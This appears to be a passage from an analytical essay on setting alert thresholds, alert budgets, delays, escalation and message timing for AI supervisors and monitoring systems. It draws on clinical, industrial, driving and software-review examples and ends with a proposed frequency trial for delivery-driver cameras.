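Suppose the system puts the probability of a real fault at *p*. Correcting a real fault brings a benefit *B* if the person heeds the correction. A needless correction costs *C* in lost attention and annoyance. The expected gain from speaking is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

If one correction that is right and heeded does as much good as 20 needless ones do harm, the system should speak whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) give the same formula for medical treatment and note that the ratio of the two harms is usually subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

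The formula can also be used to work out how someone weighs the two kinds of error from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, whether or not he has ever put it that way. A company whose cameras beep once the probability reaches 10% is treating the benefit of one heeded alert as equal to the harm of nine needless ones.

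However, the company gets much of *B*, while the driver bears most of *C*. If the right threshold for the company and driver together were 5%, an employer that counted only a fifth of the driver's annoyance would set it at about 1%.

Doctors can also gather more information before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds. Below the lower one a doctor should withhold treatment, above the upper one the doctor should treat, and in between the doctor should test first. An AI supervisor could ask a question in the middle range. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes this for health wearables. A language model asks the wearer about symptoms and recent activity, then alerts the wearer, stays silent or asks again. Chakraborty tried it on only one person, so there is little evidence yet that it works. Questions also interrupt people, but a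 headset that asked a cook whether the fryer guard was off for cleaning would do less harm than one that wrongly scolded the cook.

### When compliance depends on accuracy

The basic rule assumes that people heed every true correction. If they heed only a share *h* of them, the benefit shrinks to *hB* and the threshold rises to *C* / (*C* + *hB*). If *B* is 20 times *C*, the threshold rises from 5% to 9% when people heed half the true corrections, and to 33% when they heed a tenth.

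But *h* depends on the threshold, because a lower threshold usually means a lower PPV. For comparison, we can add a stricter setting to the earlier example of 1,000 moments, 20 of them dangerous. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| False alerts | 162 | 8 |
| PPV | 10% | 60% |
| Dangers corrected if people respond in proportion to PPV | 1.8 | 7.2 |
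| Dangers corrected if people always respond 90% of the time | 16.2 | 10.8 |

The best threshold therefore depends on how people react. If they respond to alerts at a rate that matches the PPV, as most students did in Bliss's experiment, they correct four times as many dangers under the strict setting as under the loose one. If they respond to 90% of alerts whatever the PPV, they correct 50% more dangers under the loose setting, but they also act on about 146 false alerts instead of seven.

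An operator who doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth can still use the table. The loose setting flags 18 dangers and the strict setting flags 12, so the loose setting gets more dangers corrected only if people respond to its alerts more than two-thirds as often as they respond to the strict setting's. A company could measure both response rates by trying each setting for a few weeks.

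If people respond in proportion to PPV, a system that makes *H* hits and *F* false alerts leads them to correct *H*²/(*H* + *F*) dangers. An extra alert raises this number only if its own probability of being right is more than half the current PPV, a threshold of 30% at the strict setting. Moving from the strict to the loose setting adds 160 alerts, of which six are right, or under 4%. The extra alerts fail this test even if a false alert does no direct harm, because they make people less likely to act on the other alerts.

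People will probably keep responding more reliably to alerts they can check at a glance, so a speeding warning can probably have a looser threshold than a comment on someone's tone of voice, even if the same camera or headset gives both.

### Error rates per moment and alerts per hour

A system that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless moments can still raise many false alarms if there are many such moments. In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) designed a warning for drivers that uses microphones to detect vehicles hidden behind a corner. When they limited the share of hazard-free readings that could count as a hazard to 1%, 2% and 5%, the system gave 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour on recordings from blind junctions.

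The system takes a reading every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1% of that is 360. There were fewer alarms than this, presumably because neighbouring readings tend to be wrong together and trigger a single alarm.

These hourly rates are rough. Xu and Sankar had only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so each alarm adds nearly ten to the hourly rate, and the figure of 107 comes from about 11 alarms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19 to 214, and even 19 an hour would be an alarm about every three minutes. With the 2% limit, the system still detected 88% of the hidden vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view, so a designer might accept many false alarms in return. But the designer would need to know the hourly rate as well as the percentage to make that choice.

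The loose setting in the table has the same problem. If a moment lasts a minute, the setting's 162 false alerts work out to about ten an hour. If a moment lasts a second, they work out to 583 an hour, and even the strict setting produces 29 an hour.

### Setting a threshold in words

A language model that comments on someone's work may not give a probability to compare with a threshold. Penda's AI Consult, for example, returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Korom and colleagues describe how the staff set the thresholds by rewriting the prompt, which defines each category and gives examples of red, yellow and green responses.

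Staff used examples to make sure that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, would trigger a red alert, because a clinician can't sensibly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. The model also gave red alerts for missing details of a patient's history. Clinicians could reasonably have recorded these details, but acting on every alert would have changed how Penda's clinicians take notes more than the managers thought realistic, so they chose a more lenient threshold. After clinicians complained, they also stopped the tool from giving alerts about history that Penda doesn't routinely collect and tests that its clinics can't do, though those alerts may have been right by the standards of a hospital in a rich country.

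Testing also revealed a fault unrelated to the threshold. If a red alert about an earlier step appeared while a clinician was typing notes, the software treated the click to acknowledge it as a reason to check the unfinished notes. That check could bring up another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge, and so on. Korom and colleagues call this a "painful cycle" of clinically inappropriate pop-ups. The engineers ended it by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

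The first design had only the red pop-ups. Testing led Penda to add the optional yellow advice and a green tick. Without the tick, clinicians had lost time waiting in case an alert was coming.

Penda reserves red alerts for probable or serious harm, so Korom and colleagues reason that these alerts are likely to be right and can safely interrupt. That follows when the harm is probable, but not when it is serious and unlikely. If a missed case of meningitis would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless alert, the system should alert the clinician even at a probability of 0.1%, and nearly all alerts at that probability will be wrong. They are still worth giving, but clinicians who judge the tool by how often red alerts are right will trust it less. It might help to state in these alerts that the danger is unlikely but serious.

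A threshold set by examples can also shift unintentionally. Penda built the tool to make switching models easy, and a new model might interpret the same examples more strictly. Logging the share of red responses before clinicians see any, as Penda's shadow mode does, would reveal such a shift.

### Firmer corrections need higher thresholds

A needless icon draws a glance, a needless pop-up breaks someone's concentration, and a needless block can stop them from doing the right thing. If *B* is 20 and these harms are scored 1, 5 and 60, the basic rule gives thresholds of about 5%, 20% and 75%. The harm scores are invented, but their order should hold for almost any system, and it is the main argument for severity tiers.

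Google applies much the same principle to software that checks its programmers' code for mistakes. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes two levels of check. A check that stops the code from building must have no effective false positives and report only problems that are easy to fix and concern correctness rather than style. A check that only adds a comment during code review may have up to 10% effective false positives. Google leaves out the usual middle level, warnings that programmers can scroll past, because its engineers repeatedly found that developers ignored them, according to a book chapter they wrote.

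An "effective false positive" is any alert after which the developer took no positive action, even if the alert was correct. One check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a certain function. About once a week someone complained that an alert was wrong, but it was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team reworded the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped. A PPV based on expert review would have been perfect both before and after the change.

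Developers can click "Not useful" on a comment, and reviewers can click "Please fix". If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a group of checks goes above 10%, the team turns off the group until its author improves it. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and developers clicked "Not useful" 250 times a day, a ratio of about 5%. Neither count includes people who ignore a comment without clicking, so the true share of unwelcome comments could be higher.

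Under the basic rule, a 10% limit means that Google treats a useless comment as doing about nine times as much harm as a useful one does good. That seems extreme for a comment that takes seconds to dismiss, unless the harm includes lost trust in all the other checks. Google had reason to worry about that trust. It had tried three times to make an earlier tool, introduced in 2006, part of developers' work, and the third attempt ended partly because false positives made developers lose confidence in the tool.

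Google also removed the settings that let individual developers hide checks they disliked. When developers complained, the team asked what annoyed them and found bugs. For example, one C++ checker was also running on files in another language and giving useless results. Nobody had reported these bugs because developers had been hiding the results.

Testing may still catch a bug that the checks miss, so *B* is smaller for software and a strict threshold does less harm. Driving has no such later check, so Google's 10% limit would be a poor one for collision warnings.

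A soft correction can also work if it is rare and the error is serious enough. Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026), in *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, report a randomised experiment with about 1,700 doctors in India and 2.81 million prescriptions. The software flagged only the most severe drug interactions, and doctors could ignore the prompts without clicking anything. Doctors who saw the prompts prescribed 8.6% fewer dangerous combinations than those who did not.

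Part of the reduction came from prescriptions in which the doctor had not removed any flagged drug, so doctors seem to have learned to avoid the combinations beforehand. They also made fewer errors of kinds the software had not yet shown them. But most of the dangerous combinations remained, some perhaps for good reasons. The experiment had no group that got blocking alerts, so it can't show that a soft prompt does better than a firm one. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the software.

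### Alert budgets

A budget caps the number of alerts in a period, and the system uses them at the moments with the highest *pB*. The designer has to decide how much attention people can spare but doesn't need to estimate *C*.

Control rooms in chemical plants and refineries have the best-known limits. Most of them use EEMUA 191, a guideline from a British-based association of equipment users. It first appeared in 1999, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is its fourth edition. The figures below come from engineering companies and IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, which draw on EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2.

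| Situation | Limit per operator |
|---|---|
| Steady running, according to ABB | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Steady running, according to Emerson | 1 to 2 in 10 minutes; act if above 3 |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset, according to ABB | Fewer than 10 alarms |
| Alarm flood, according to IChemE | Starts above 10 in 10 minutes, ends below 5 |

Emerson's table also recommends giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At Penda, nearly half of visits triggered a red alert on the first pass. That is hard to reconcile with keeping the top level for rare cases, though clinics differ from control rooms.

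Even ten alarms in ten minutes may be too many. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can handle that rate only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. At the 2% limit, Xu and Sankar's system would produce about 18 false alarms in ten minutes, which is a constant alarm flood by the plant standard. Tesla's Autopilot drivers got a reminder about every three miles, or just over three in ten minutes at 60 miles an hour, but they had to deal with them while driving, whereas dealing with alarms is a plant operator's job.

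An alert budget limits overload, but it doesn't make alerts worth heeding. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut the gas supply to Melbourne for two weeks. According to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group concerned with human error, investigators found that control room operators routinely ignored alarms. There were usually 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 during one incident. The usual daily count would probably not worry a manager today, since it is only slightly above Emerson's target of fewer than 288 and below its action threshold of 432, and several operators may have shared the alarms.

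Correction budgets also treat people unequally. If a system uses its full budget of five corrections a shift on every driver, a careful driver on a quiet route hears about trivial lapses while a reckless one hears only about the worst. Setting a cap but no minimum avoids the trivial corrections. The cap should probably not apply to the most serious tier, so that a system that has given five corrections by noon can still warn about a pedestrian in the afternoon.

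### Waiting, merging and escalating

Many faults disappear on their own within seconds, so a system that waits before speaking can avoid many needless alerts. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia* estimated how often alarms would sound for 20 babies with a lung disease whose parents monitored their blood oxygen at home. The typical baby would set off 23 alarms in eight hours with a limit of 90% oxygen saturation and no delay, but fewer than one with a limit of 80% and a 15-second delay. The drop comes from both changes together, and the lower limit also means that parents get no alarm when the baby's oxygen is between 80% and 90%.

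*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten extra seconds of delay alone might remove 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms, but only 11% of low-blood-pressure alarms. The paper calls these figures hypothetical maximums, because its data can't show which alarms would have ended on their own. It also questions whether loosening the alarm limits would be safe.

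An AI supervisor can wait ten seconds before speaking when a patient's oxygen has dipped, but a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in that time. Waiting makes sense when *p* is likely to become clearer before *B* disappears, so it suits posture, tidiness and paperwork better than driving.

For slow decisions the wait can be much longer. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built a system that flags treatment unusual for patients in a similar condition. It checks the record once a day and alerts only if the decision still appears unusual at the next check. Experts judged between 25% and 66% of its alerts to be true, with the highest share among the most unusual decisions. The researchers did not test the system without the second check, so the benefit of waiting is unknown here.

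Merging repeated alerts removes those that add no new information. Emerson's table sets a target of no "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off rapidly, and calls for action if the ten most frequent alarms make up more than 20% of the total. In the hospital ordering system that Edrees and colleagues examined, a single drug accounted for more than half of all alerts, so by Emerson's standard those alerts would be the first to address.

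An alert can also leave out what the person already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people watch 24 changing numbers from four delivery drones while a voice assistant announced problems. One version named every problem in full, in the order it arose. The other used a model of what the person had learned from a briefing, so it might say only "battery low" to someone who expected the battery of drone 3 to fail. People understood these shorter alerts almost as reliably and detected more problems overall. The second version also chose which problems to mention, so the improvement can't be attributed to brevity alone. The researchers had written the briefings, so they could build the model from what people had been told, whereas an AI supervisor in a warehouse would have to guess this.

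Escalation starts with the least disruptive signal and moves to a more disruptive one if nothing changes. This makes sense because *B* often grows while a fault lasts. For example, a driver who has looked down for four seconds is in more danger than one who has looked down for two. But the lack of a response is ambiguous. Korom and colleagues note that a clinician may end a visit with the alert still red because they didn't see it, didn't read it or chose not to act. A louder alert helps in the first case and perhaps the second. In the third, the clinician has already considered the advice, and repeating it more loudly only adds to *C*.

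A system that lets people reject a correction with one tap could tell these cases apart. After a rejection, it should escalate only if the danger is serious enough to override a considered refusal. Fixed steps have another weakness, which is that Autopilot's drivers apparently learned how long the first stage lasted and used that time. Basing each step on measures of danger, such as speed and the distance to the car ahead, would make the timing harder to learn and easier to justify.

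### Timing that adapts to the person

If people tire of messages and recover when the messages stop, a system can do better by spacing them out. Researchers have studied this mainly with phone apps that encourage exercise, using micro-randomised trials, which Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues introduced in *Micro-Randomized Trials* as a way of developing such apps. At each of many moments, the app randomly sends or withholds a message. Comparing what people do just after a message with what they do when one is withheld shows the effect of a single message, and how that effect changes over time.

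HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, was an early case. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), it had five decision points a day, for a total of 7,770 possible decision points across 37 people, and a 60% chance of a suggestion at each. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) reports that the designers first aimed for an average of two suggestions a day, to limit the burden and the risk of habituation. People could also silence the app for one to eight hours.

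Over the six weeks, a suggestion added an average of 35 steps to the typical 253 that people took in the next half hour, though chance could just about explain this gain. At the start, a suggestion had added 167 steps. The effect shrank among people who had volunteered for the study and could choose the times of day when suggestions might come.

The pattern was less clear in a later trial of 112 heart patients, who received text messages tailored to the time, the weather and how long they had been enrolled (HCPLive, 2024). Among those with an Apple Watch, messages raised step counts by about 10% in the first month, though this was only a trend, by 1% over the next three months and by 6% in the last two. The effect may have increased again because of the season or by chance. Rest from the messages can't be a simple explanation, because they continued throughout.

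An invented example shows how spacing out messages can help. Suppose a message loses a fifth of its effect each time the system uses it, and every hour it regains a tenth of whatever it has lost. A message sent every hour settles at about 36% of its original effect, and one sent every two hours at 54%. Hourly messages still do more good in total, because there are twice as many of them. But if each message also does harm equal to a fifth of a fresh message's benefit, messages every two hours do more net good than messages every one, three or four hours.

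In practice, nobody knows these rates in advance, and they differ between people. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) treats learning them as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. In this version, called ROGUE, an option's payoff falls with use and recovers with rest.

*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model of how people tire of prompts and recover to data from a trial with office workers. Every half hour, the trial's algorithm chose between no message, a prompt to stand and a prompt to move. In simulations, the paper's new version of the algorithm produced nearly a minute more standing per half hour than the next best method. However, the simulated workers tired and recovered exactly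 as the model assumes, and real workers may not.

The model's biggest assumption for an AI supervisor is that people tire of each message separately, so a prompt to stand loses its effect only when the system uses that prompt. This doesn't describe a driver who is sick of the camera in general, and such general annoyance would be the main reason to hold back minor corrections so that people keep heeding the serious ones. An algorithm could also wrongly stop giving seat-belt reminders to a driver because the driver ignores them. Adaptive timing is therefore safer for optional advice than for hazards.

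Li and colleagues also found that an algorithm that learns quickly soon stops using options that look weak, which leaves researchers too little data to measure those options' effects properly. They addressed this by keeping every option's probability above a minimum. In simulations with 15 people, this raised the chance of detecting a real effect to above 90% but made results modestly worse.

### A trial that varies only frequency

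The same minimum is useful for the missing trial, which would vary how often drivers are corrected while keeping accuracy fixed. Suppose a delivery company's cameras generate 15 minor corrections per driver per shift, about cornering or following distance, and half of them are right. Drivers always hear urgent warnings. A lottery decides whether they hear each minor correction, with odds that depend on the driver's group.

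| Group | Chance of hearing each correction | Heard per shift | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 50% | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Frequent | 80% | 12 | 6 |

The lottery selects corrections regardless of whether they are right, so the share of heard corrections that are right (the PPV) starts at 50% in every group. Every group hears some corrections but not all, so researchers can compare heard and withheld corrections for every driver, as in HeartSteps.

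The PPV will fall below 50% if the corrections work. If drivers in the frequent group halve their real faults while the camera makes as many mistakes as before, their PPV would fall to 33%, and any loss of compliance could then come from distrust rather than frequency. To track this, reviewers who don't know the driver's group would need to check a sample of corrections every week, including withheld ones. The company could then withhold more of the corrections the camera is least sure of in that group, and deliver the rest more often so the groups still differ in frequency.

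The main outcome would be the share of right corrections that drivers act on, with wrong corrections counted separately. Researchers would also need the total number of faults fixed. If drivers acted on 70% of right corrections in the quiet group and 40% in the frequent group, fatigue would look serious, but the frequent group would still fix 2.4 faults a shift, compared with about one in the quiet group.

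The number of drivers matters more than the number of corrections, because each driver belongs to one group. If drivers' compliance rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a ten-point difference between two groups with 80% power takes about 63 drivers in each. A medium-sized fleet could have enough drivers for three groups. The trial should last at least six months, and preferably longer, because the gains from the hand-washing badges took a long time to reverse.

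Researchers also need to know how people drive when the camera isn't evaluating them. Roadside sensors on the delivery routes could record the speed and following distance of passing vans and report only group averages. Drivers would agree to this beforehand, with a guarantee that no manager sees individual results. In the last two months, the company would turn off the minor corrections, tell the drivers, and keep the roadside sensors running. If drivers in the frequent group had the best camera records but the roadside sensors showed them following other vehicles as closely as everyone else, the extra corrections would have taught them to do well on camera rather than to keep a safer distance.
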